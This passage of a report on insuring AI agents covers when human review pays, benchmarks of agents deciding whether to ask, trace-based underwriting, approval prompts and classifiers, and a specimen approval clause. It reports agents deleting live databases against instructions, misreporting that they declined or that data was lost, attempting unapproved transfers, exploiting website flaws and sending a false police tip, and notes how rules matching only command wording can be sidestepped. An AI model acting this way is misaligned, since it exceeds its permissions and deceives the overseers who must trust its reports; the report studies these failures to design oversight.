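A review costs money whether or not it catches anything. Chen's interface decides when to request one, but not whether the review pays for itself. A simple rule is to ask a person when the expected loss avoided is at least the cost of asking:

*p* × *L* × *r* ≥ *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action causes a loss, *L* is the size of that loss, *r* is the share of such losses that the reviewer stops, and *c* is the cost of the review.

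Suppose our retailer's agent proposes a refund with a 2% chance of a $40,000 loss. A reviewer stops 60% of such losses, and each review costs $25. The review avoids an average loss of 0.02 × $40,000 × 0.6 = $480, so it is well worth its cost. If another refund has a 1% chance of a $200 loss, the review avoids an average loss of only $1.20, so it isn't worth $25.

With this reviewer, a review pays for itself once the expected loss reaches about $42. A $10,000 refund reaches that level if it has a 0.42% (about 1 in 240) chance of being fraudulent. The retailer's $10,000 approval threshold is therefore reasonable if at least that share of its large refunds are fraudulent.

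The cost of a review includes the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. If the manager wrongly refuses one refund in every 100 reviewed, and each mistake loses a customer worth $1,000, that adds an average of $10 to the cost of each review.

The share of losses a reviewer stops is harder to estimate. It is unlikely to be 100%, because *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an agent's steps missed small but important errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad cases into the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the retailer planted 20 fraudulent refund requests and its manager refused 12, the estimate would be 60%. With only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

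Unnecessary reviews can also make the necessary ones worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a limited budget and shows that a system requesting more reviews can get worse results, because reviewers tire. If reviewing many $200 refunds cut the manager's catch rate from 60% to 50%, each review of the risky $40,000 refund would prevent $80 less in losses.

### Whose losses count

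Insurance splits the benefit of a review between the insurer and the retailer. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $30,000 of the $40,000 loss, so the review saves the insurer $360 and the retailer $120. Both amounts exceed $25, but the two will not always agree on whether a review is worth its cost. The table shows the average saving from a review that stops 60% of losses.

| Proposed action | Insurer saves | Retailer saves | Customers save | Total |
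|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with a 2% chance of a $40,000 loss | $360 | $120 | $0 | $480 |
| Refund with a 0.3% chance of a $40,000 loss | $54 | $18 | $0 | $72 |
| Refund with a 2% chance of a $9,000 loss | $0 | $108 | $0 | $108 |
| Email with a 1% chance of costing the retailer $500 and its customers $10,000 that they cannot recover | $0 | $3 | $60 | $63 |

All four reviews are worth $25 if everyone's losses count. The retailer pays for the reviews, so it would skip the second and fourth if no one required them. The insurer would want the second review but has no financial reason to require the third or fourth.

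An insurer that pays nothing towards reviews may also ask for too many, because it would gain from a review of any refund that could lose more than $10,000, however unlikely the loss. The insurer and the retailer can reduce this conflict by sharing the cost. If the insurer contributed $10 to the second review, the retailer would pay $15 to save $18, and the insurer would still save more than it contributed.

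Cost-sharing does not help the customers in the last row, because neither party to the contract bears their loss. The retailer would have a reason to count that loss if the law required it to compensate the customers.

### From unreadable letters to learning to defer

In 1957 and 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow published work on machines that recognise printed characters. A machine could leave an unclear letter unidentified, for instance so that a person could read it. Under Chow's rule, it does this when its chance of being right falls below a level that depends on how bad a mistake is compared with leaving the letter unidentified.

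DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule of the same form for language-model agents. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If asking a person costs $25 and an error costs $100, the agent should ask unless it is at least 75% sure. If an error costs $40,000, it should ask unless it is about 99.94% sure. These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer stops only 60% of losses, the 99.94% threshold falls slightly, to 99.90%. An agent that applied either of those two thresholds to large refunds would have to distinguish a 99.8% chance of being right from a 99.95% chance, which requires very precise estimates.

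Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, accounts for the person's mistakes. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the first such framework to 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a model either to answer or to pass the case to an expert, depending partly on the expert's accuracy.

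The value of a review depends on how well the reviewer can spot problems in that kind of task. Suppose a retailer's finance manager catches 80% of fraudulent refunds but only 10% of harmful database commands, and each review costs $25. If each action has a 2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the manager's review saves an average of $80 on a refund and $10 on a database command. Only the refund review is worth its cost, so the retailer should send the command to an engineer instead.

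Choosing a reviewer can also involve choosing what information the reviewer sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both the expert and the information that expert receives, counting the cost of each. If retrieving the original order cost $5 and raised the manager's catch rate from 60% to 90%, it would save another $240 on the risky $40,000 refund.

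Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, lets an agent hand over a task partway through. The helper here is a stronger AI model, which may also be wrong. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its own chance of success is below

*q* − *γ*/*L*,

where *q* is the helper's chance of success, *γ* is the cost of asking and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. If the helper is right 95% of the time, asking costs $25 and an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 92.5%. An agent that is 90% likely to succeed should ask. If an error costs only $400, the threshold drops to about 88.8%, and the same agent should carry on.

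Shaikh proves that the extra cost of using estimates depends on how accurately the agent judges its chance of success. Improving that judgement therefore matters more than refining the decision rule. In a test with a small and a larger coding model, handing tasks over partway through gave better results than checking finished answers at the same cost.

The theory assumes that the helper's accuracy does not depend on how the agent's work is going. This may not be true of human reviewers, because a forged email that convinces the agent may convince the manager too. The manager could then be least useful in the cases where the agent most needs help.

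### Whether language models know when to ask

An agent that asks good questions can do much better work. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from software tasks and found that letting agents ask for the missing details improved performance by up to 74%. But the agents struggled to tell which instructions were incomplete.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 database and coding tasks. Annotators removed important information from each task or made it ambiguous or contradictory. One database question, for example, asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick." The agent usually had to start work before it could notice such a problem. It could then question another language model playing the role of a person, which supplied the missing fact only if the question was about it.

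The table compares how many tasks the models solved when they had all the information and when they had to decide whether to ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must decide | Coding, full information | Coding, must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
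| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The benchmark also scores the agent's questions using Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five gets 14.5%, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. The best result was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

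In 45% of one group of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer without asking a question. Training on such tasks helped a smaller model ask better questions and solve more tasks, including some in the domain it had not trained on.

These tasks test whether an agent notices missing information, which is only part of what an insurer needs. For example, a fraudulent refund request may be complete and clear. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more reasons to stop, including conflicting evidence, failed tools and high stakes. It uses 263 pairs of software-generated tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse the other or ask about it.

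The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back. They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as moving money, than when it only required a report.

In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then said it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. After a loss, an insurer should therefore rely on the approval gate's log rather than the agent's report of what it did.

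Models also differ greatly in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it without requesting human review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would request review half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, which implies that they would usually request review even when the prediction was certain to be correct. A retailer that switched models could see its number of reviews change sharply even if its instructions stayed the same.

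When an error cost four times as much as asking, a model from the Qwen family made the right choice in 62.0% of cases. Telling the model the relative costs and letting it reason at length raised its score to 78.8%. Fine-tuning it on worked examples of the cost calculation raised the score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But the score fell to about 84% when the model wasn't given an estimate of how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Nobody can give the retailer's agent an equally reliable estimate for each refund.

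All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An insurer would still need to test the model the retailer uses before relying on it to decide when to ask for human review.

### Estimating a claim from an agent's log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes trace-economic underwriting, a method that takes this decision away from the agent. A trace is the log of an agent's tool calls. The insured unit is one task that an agent carries out for one customer, together with its trace, because the same action can cost different customers very different amounts.

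The method turns a trace into an expected claim as follows:

1. Software sorts each action into one of nine classes, such as reading, messaging, deleting or moving money. Like the seven classes in Chen's interface, they follow fixed rules and do not depend on the agent's judgement.
2. Each action gets a score for how hard it is to undo. Reading gets 0, sending an email gets 0.8 and a permanent deletion gets 1. The software multiplies this by a weighted sum of scores for the action's reach, the agent's uncertainty, its position in the task and how clearly the log would link a loss to it. An action that someone can fully undo therefore scores 0.
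3. The software combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a chance of failure.
4. It multiplies that chance by the likely loss for this customer, then adjusts for the deductible, the policy limit and doubts about the cause. The result is the expected claim.

The method calls for a review or another control when it would reduce the expected claim by more than it costs. This is the rule from the start of this section, except that it counts only the insurer's savings. For the refund with a 2% chance of a $40,000 loss, the savings counted would be $360 instead of $480.

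In one example, a coding agent fixes how a customer's software reads dates, then changes a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions only read or test something, so they score 0. Editing the code scores 0.081 and changing the database scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. They assume that a control removes 72% of a preventable loss. Ignoring the deductible and other adjustments, an $80 review by an engineer would therefore reduce the expected loss by about $4,646.

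They then compared ways of choosing tasks for review, using 1,000 real logs from coding agents. They measured tail risk with CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

| How the system chooses tasks | Share reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of deletions, database actions and financial actions | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Expected saving exceeds the review cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
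| Recommendations from a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The cost rule left about the same tail risk as the AI panel with just over a third as many reviews. If each review cost $80, the rule would save about $26,000 over the 1,000 tasks. It also did better than the fixed list and required fewer reviews.

Xu and colleagues report that the cost rule reduced tail risk by 72% compared with no review. This is weak evidence that reviews work, because the researchers assumed that a control removes 72% of a preventable loss. The rule seems to have selected almost all the worst cases, and the simulation then reduced each loss by the assumed amount. If reviewers stopped only 30% of losses, tail risk could not fall by more than 30%. The useful finding is that the rule chose tasks efficiently, based on the method's own loss estimates.

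The labels behind those estimates have some support from a second expert, who reviewed suggested labels for 300 logs and accepted 295 unchanged. But people often accept a suggested answer they would not have chosen themselves. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the loss is marked as fully justified in only 53.7% of cases and at least partly justified in the rest. The expert's review therefore supports the general ranking of risks more than the dollar amounts.

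Xu and colleagues took those amounts from scenarios based on public incidents and other published costs, because insurers have no suitable history of AI-agent claims. The ranking of the main policies held up when they varied the assumptions 500 times, so it does not depend on one exact set of numbers. It could still be wrong if all the scenarios share the same mistake.

The real logs are also a poor match for our retailer. All of them come from coding agents, and the method classified only 41 of the 1,000 as financial work. Its parser identifies financial actions partly by their vocabulary, so some of the 41 may be programming tasks that mention payments. In a separate test on 5,000 logs, the method gave a failed task a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

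Xu and colleagues claim that agents are insurable in this way only in narrow roles with defined tasks, permissions and types of loss. An agent that handles refunds might qualify, but one that sets its own goals would not, because an insurer would have no comparable past tasks from which to estimate its losses.

### A fixed list or a learned threshold

The retailer's policy could list the actions that need approval, such as refunds above $10,000 and permanent deletions. It could instead require approval whenever a risk score passes a threshold learned from past data. In the coding test, the second approach required human review of fewer tasks and left less risk. It could also flag a suspicious run of small refunds, which a list based on refund size would miss.

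A list is much easier to apply to a disputed claim than a learned score. The claims adjuster needs to know only what the action was and whether a person approved it beforehand. The retailer can also learn in advance from the list what it must do. With a learned score, the two sides could argue about the data, the software version and every weight in the calculation.

In the database example, one detail of the calculation could determine whether anyone had to review the database change. Xu and colleagues give extra weight to the riskiest actions in a log, which their method defines as the top 20%. That would be two of the ten actions, but their calculation uses only the riskiest one. Averaging the top two would lower the estimated chance of failure from 22% to about 13%, which is below the 15% threshold for an alert in their example. It would be unfair if the retailer's cover depended on a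 calculation that the retailer could not check when the agent acted.

A session score can also be manipulated. Because it partly averages across the log, adding forty harmless reads to the example would lower the estimated chance of failure from 22% to 19%, even though the database change is the same. A learned threshold for an insurance policy should therefore apply to each risky action as well as to the whole task.

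The insurer could avoid some disputes by specifying one software version for the policy period and having the approval gate record each score before the action runs. After a loss, the parties would then check whether the recorded score exceeded the threshold and whether someone approved the action. They could still disagree about whether the gate had the right data, but they would not have to recalculate the risk already knowing that the action had led to a loss.

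Combining fixed rules with risk scores may work better. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An insurer could make cover depend only on the list and the spending limit, and offer a discount to a retailer that also reviews actions with high risk scores. The retailer would not lose its cover just because the score failed to flag a fraudulent refund below the limit.

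## Approval prompts in deployed agents and what human reviewers catch

Many AI agents already ask a person for permission before they act, so an insurer could base an approval condition on these prompts. Most public evidence about them concerns coding agents, which edit files, run commands and can sometimes reach live databases. In the largest experiment so far, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

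### Which actions trigger a prompt

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes, which differ in how much the agent can do before a person has to answer a prompt.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other read-only commands | Before most edits, commands and network access |
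| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Before most other commands |
| Plan | Research for a proposed plan | Normally once, before any edits begin |
| Auto | Routine actions, and others that a second AI model allows | When the user's own rules require it, or after repeated blocks |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and those the user has approved in advance | Never, because the software refuses everything else |
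| Bypass | Almost everything | Almost never |

Despite its name, the "Accept edits" mode also lets the agent delete files in the project folder, so a firm that promised its insurer that a human would approve every deletion could break that promise by choosing this mode. Approving a plan can also switch the agent to auto mode, so one click may replace dozens of later prompts.

Manual mode used to be the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and the company later extended the change to other plans. If an insurance policy had required a firm to "keep the default approval prompts," this change would have removed most of the requirement's effect. A policy should instead name the actions that need approval.

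In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks each action that is not routine or covered by a rule. By default it blocks mass deletions in cloud storage, changes to production systems and sending sensitive data to outsiders, among many other things. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software normally goes back to asking the user for approval.

Users can also write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require approval each time. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt creates a rule that allows similar actions in future. Anthropic says that the software enforces these rules and that instructions to the model do not change them. A rule therefore works like an approval gate, but some rules match only the wording of a command, so an agent may be able to do the same thing with a different command.

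Anthropic has similar controls for agents that do other work. Its browser agent can open a page the user named, but in auto mode the classifier blocks actions that could send the page's contents or login details to another site. Anthropic says that Cowork, its agent for office tasks, refuses an action if the safety check cannot run. A company can also require human approval each time an agent uses certain outside services. If our retailer required it for the payment system, a person would see each request even in auto mode.

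### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a "code and action freeze." The agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025) and to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). It still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

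The agent had direct access to that database, and no approval gate seems to have held the command. The freeze was apparently just an instruction. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones and promising a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases would have prevented this loss even with no one available to approve the agent's actions.

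The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. An insurer should therefore check the backups before it accepts an agent's account of how much a firm has lost.

Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't deploy until I review" as a reason to block the action. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the software may have dropped that message while shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends that users who need a firm guarantee add a rule forbidding the action.

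### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a password problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. However, the rule Crane quotes refers to commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so read literally it did not cover this deletion.

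The agent found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

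Railway had a safeguard on only one of the two routes to the database. A person who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once without asking for confirmation. Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. An insurer would want to know, because a prompt in Cursor might have stopped the command before it reached Railway.

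Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, so it overstates the final loss. Even so, his customers spent a Saturday without their booking records while he rebuilt them from payments, calendars and emails. This disruption would probably have made up much of any insurance claim.

By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. Crane had wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. The delay has the advantage of not depending on a reviewer's judgement, though someone must notice the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample.

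PocketOS's managers did not know that a token for web addresses could delete a database, so if the company had warranted that a person would approve every deletion of live data, it could easily have broken that warranty without knowing it. An insurer could prevent more of these losses by also requiring firms to keep powerful tokens where their agents cannot find them.

### Models that get around a restriction

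The Replit and PocketOS agents went ahead despite their instructions. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude models that also got around restrictions on outside websites. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the report describes models exploiting basic software flaws to run commands. Some models accessed data that a site offered only for a fee.

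In another case, a model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. That gap contributed to the incident. A policy that required approval only for refunds and deletions would have a similar gap, because the retailer's agent could still send a false report about a customer without approval.

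These incidents show that an insurer cannot assume an agent will stop when a gate blocks its request, because the agent may look for another route. They do not show how often models behave this way. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

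An approval gate can work well if it also covers what the agent tries after its first attempt fails. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. A classifier blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for what happens when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. A manager with approval fatigue might approve a refund without reading the request, while one with automation bias might read it and approve it because they assume the agent is right.

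Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic reports. Many also arrange to see fewer of them:

- 62% have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.
- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands, as of June 2026. Most of these rules appear to be so broad that they allow almost any command.

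A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands may be safe.

To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

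The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, or about 5%, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

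The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The experiment may understate how well human reviewers perform, because the testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been unusable.

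Still, these weaknesses probably don't explain all of such a large gap. If our retailer's manager caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, a $25 review would pay for itself only if the expected loss were at least about $184, compared with $42 for a manager who caught 60%. A finance manager who can check each refund against the original order may do much better than a tester reading unfamiliar commands, but the retailer would have to test this.

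Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, however, because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. It also relies on another AI model's grading of the harm.

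### Fewer prompts with better information

Individual permission prompts may be a poor test of human review because they are too frequent and explain too little. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so before the agent starts writing commands, a user can see that the task will replace a database.

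The comparison is encouraging but does not show that people catch 13 times as many dangers in plans. A user may reject a safe plan because it would take too long or solve the wrong problem. To test the reply properly, researchers would need to hide the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single command, then compare how often people noticed it.

The experiment suggests that fewer prompts would help but would not be enough. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. A retailer that cut its approval requests from fifty a day to five should therefore also improve what each request shows, for instance by displaying the original order and highlighting a change of bank account.

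Better information seemed to help the automatic reviewer. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not. Human reviewers might benefit from the same context, though they may not read it.

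Some users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The engineer's story is an example Anthropic chose to publish, so it shows that the arrangement is practical but not that it reduces losses.

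An insurer could adopt the same division. The retailer would let an automatic check handle routine actions and write "always ask" rules for the few actions the policy names. Claude Code still shows the prompts from those rules in auto mode. When one of the user's own rules forces a prompt, it also leaves out the button for switching to auto mode, because switching would not remove the prompt.

The insurer should not treat the classifier's decision as a person's approval unless the policy allows it. The classifier may review commands better than a person does, but a policy that requires "a person" to approve a deletion would probably not cover one that only software had checked. For some actions, the insurer might reasonably accept approval from either a person or the classifier.

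### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

European law already sets out what effective human oversight involves, though not yet as a duty in force. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
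- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each action. A firm could comply by giving a trained employee a clear view of the agent's work and a reliable way to stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires firms that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

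The EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in listed fields, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Firms must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

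Our retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened its job applicants probably would. An insurer could still borrow from Article 14 for either agent. An employee who may only click "approve," or who expects trouble from a manager for every delay, lacks the authority to oversee refunds effectively. The policy could require that reviewers be free to refuse and be trained in the kinds of fraud they are likely to see.

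Terms that require reviewers to remain aware of automation bias are harder to enforce than a requirement to obtain approval. After a loss, an insurer can easily check a training certificate or a written procedure, but it cannot easily establish whether a manager remained aware of the bias when approving a particular action.

### What a log can prove

The approval record matters a great deal in a disputed claim. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code can log an event each time someone or something accepts or rejects an action, and a claims adjuster could use these logs.

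| Question | What the log can show |
|---|---|
| Did a person answer a prompt? | Usually, because it labels a user's choice differently from an automatic decision |
| Who was it? | The account, if the user had signed in, but not who was at the keyboard |
| When did they answer? | The date and time |
| What did they approve? | The name of the tool, and the full command only if the firm has switched on detailed logging |
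| Did an earlier approval cover the action? | Only that the decision was automatic, not which setting or earlier approval allowed it |
| Did they understand the risk? | No |

In the interactive version, the log uses the same label for a single approval and for permission to edit files for the rest of the session. It records later edits under that permission as automatic decisions, along with actions that a company rule allowed or that the software considers safe. If an insurance policy required fresh approval for each change, the adjuster would have to reconstruct which edits had been approved individually. The log also records changes of permission mode, which would help show that someone had switched to bypass mode an hour before a loss.

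Firms also have to set up the logging before they need it. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Code's logging is off until a firm enables it and hides the details of commands by default. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also record whether a rule or a person approved a command. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to those logs, suggests keeping a random 10% of events for routine monitoring because a large team generates so many. That would be fine for watching costs, but a retailer that applied it to approvals would probably have no record of a disputed refund. Vaughan also suggests copying the events to storage that nobody can alter.

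An adjuster may also need to know exactly what the manager saw on the screen. In Anthropic's experiment, the software displayed a dangerous command but never ran it. A faulty or compromised agent could instead display a $40 refund and issue one for $40,000. A log of the executed command would not reveal the mismatch, which is another reason for the approval gate to save what it displayed.

A complete log entry, with the right name, time and text, cannot prove that the manager understood the request. Each of the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command could have left one. Patterns across many entries reveal more. For example, the insurer would have reason to doubt the reviews if a manager had answered 60 requests in two minutes.

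The manager's record on planted fraudulent requests would be better evidence. A good record would show that the manager usually did more than click a button when reviewing requests, though it would not show whether the manager had read the request for the $50,000 refund that went wrong.

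## A specimen approval clause tried on six disputed claims

Even a complete approval log helps settle a claim only if the policy makes clear what the retailer had to do. The clause below is an illustration written for this report, not wording from the market. It assumes the policy covers losses caused by the retailer's AI agent, with a $10,000 deductible.

| Paragraph | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
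| 1. Covered actions | A person must approve each of these actions before an AI agent takes it: (a) a payment or refund above $10,000; (b) a deletion or change of data that the policyholder cannot reverse; (c) a commitment to an outsider worth more than $10,000. The action's actual effect decides whether this paragraph applies, whatever any software calls it. | An adjuster can check an amount or an effect more easily than a phrase such as "high-risk action." Chen also classes actions by effect, not by the tool's name. |
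| 2. Approver | The approver must hold a role listed in the schedule and must not have requested the action. | A clerk cannot approve their own request, and the retailer cannot quietly send difficult requests to a more lenient colleague. |
| 3. Information | The approval gate must show the approver the amount, the recipient, the action's effect and the original order or other supporting record. | A manager who sees only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice the agent's mistake. |
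| 4. Duration | An approval covers one action, exactly as shown, and expires after 24 hours. | One click on "always allow" should not cover months of later refunds. |
| 5. Record | Before the action runs, the gate must save who approved it, when, and what they saw. Failure to keep this record does not by itself affect cover. | A disk failure should not cost the retailer its claim, although it would then need other proof of the approval. |
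| 6. No answer | If nobody answers within four hours, the gate must ask the deputy named in the schedule. If the deputy does not answer within four more, the agent must save the action as a draft. | Silence never counts as approval, but one person's absence should not hold up work for long. |
| 7. Result | The insurer is not liable for a loss that arises from a covered action taken without the approval that paragraphs 1 to 4 require. It has no other remedy for breach of this clause. | Without the second sentence, a court might treat the clause as a warranty and suspend the rest of the cover, as the 2015 Act allows. |

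### How courts would read the clause

No court decision described here concerns a clause like this one, so the results of the six claims are inferences from decisions on other kinds of insurance.

An English court interprets a policy's words in context and, if a real doubt remains, reads them against the insurer, which usually wrote them. In the UK Supreme Court's *Impact Funding Solutions Limited v AIG Europe Insurance Ltd* (2016), a lender tried to recover more than £580,000 from the insurer of an insolvent law firm. The policy excluded losses from the firm's breach of contracts with its suppliers, and the lender wanted the court to read that exclusion narrowly. Lord Hodge refused because he found no ambiguity. He quoted an 1889 judgment under which courts should use the rule to remove a doubt, not to create one. A retailer therefore cannot win just by showing that the clause could have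 been clearer.

English courts also avoid literal readings that no business would have intended. In 2008 the Court of Appeal considered a warranty that the owner or an experienced skipper would be aboard a fishing trawler "at all times." A fire broke out while the trawler was moored at a quay and the crew were ashore. The court reasoned that the words could not be meant literally, because they would then apply even when the boat was in storage, and it resolved the ambiguity against the insurer. A policyholder could make the same argument about a promise that a person will supervise an AI agent "at all times."

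Many American states go further to help policyholders. *An Analysis of Interpretation of Insurance Contracts* (Henry, 2017) reports that 44 states had adopted special rules for reading insurance contracts by June 2014. Under a strict version of these rules, the court reads an ambiguous term against the insurer without considering outside evidence, such as emails from the negotiations.

The American Law Institute's restatement of liability insurance law, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Contract Interpretation*, treats a term as ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable meaning when applied to the facts of the claim. "Approve" could therefore be clear when nobody clicked anything but ambiguous when someone clicked without reading. Open Casebook's *RLLI Section 4* quotes one justification for interpreting ambiguous terms against the insurer: it spreads the cost of unclear wording over all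 policyholders. A large retailer that negotiated its own clause might get less help from this rule. Zalma on Insurance describes a New York case in which the court refused to apply it for a policyholder with bargaining power.

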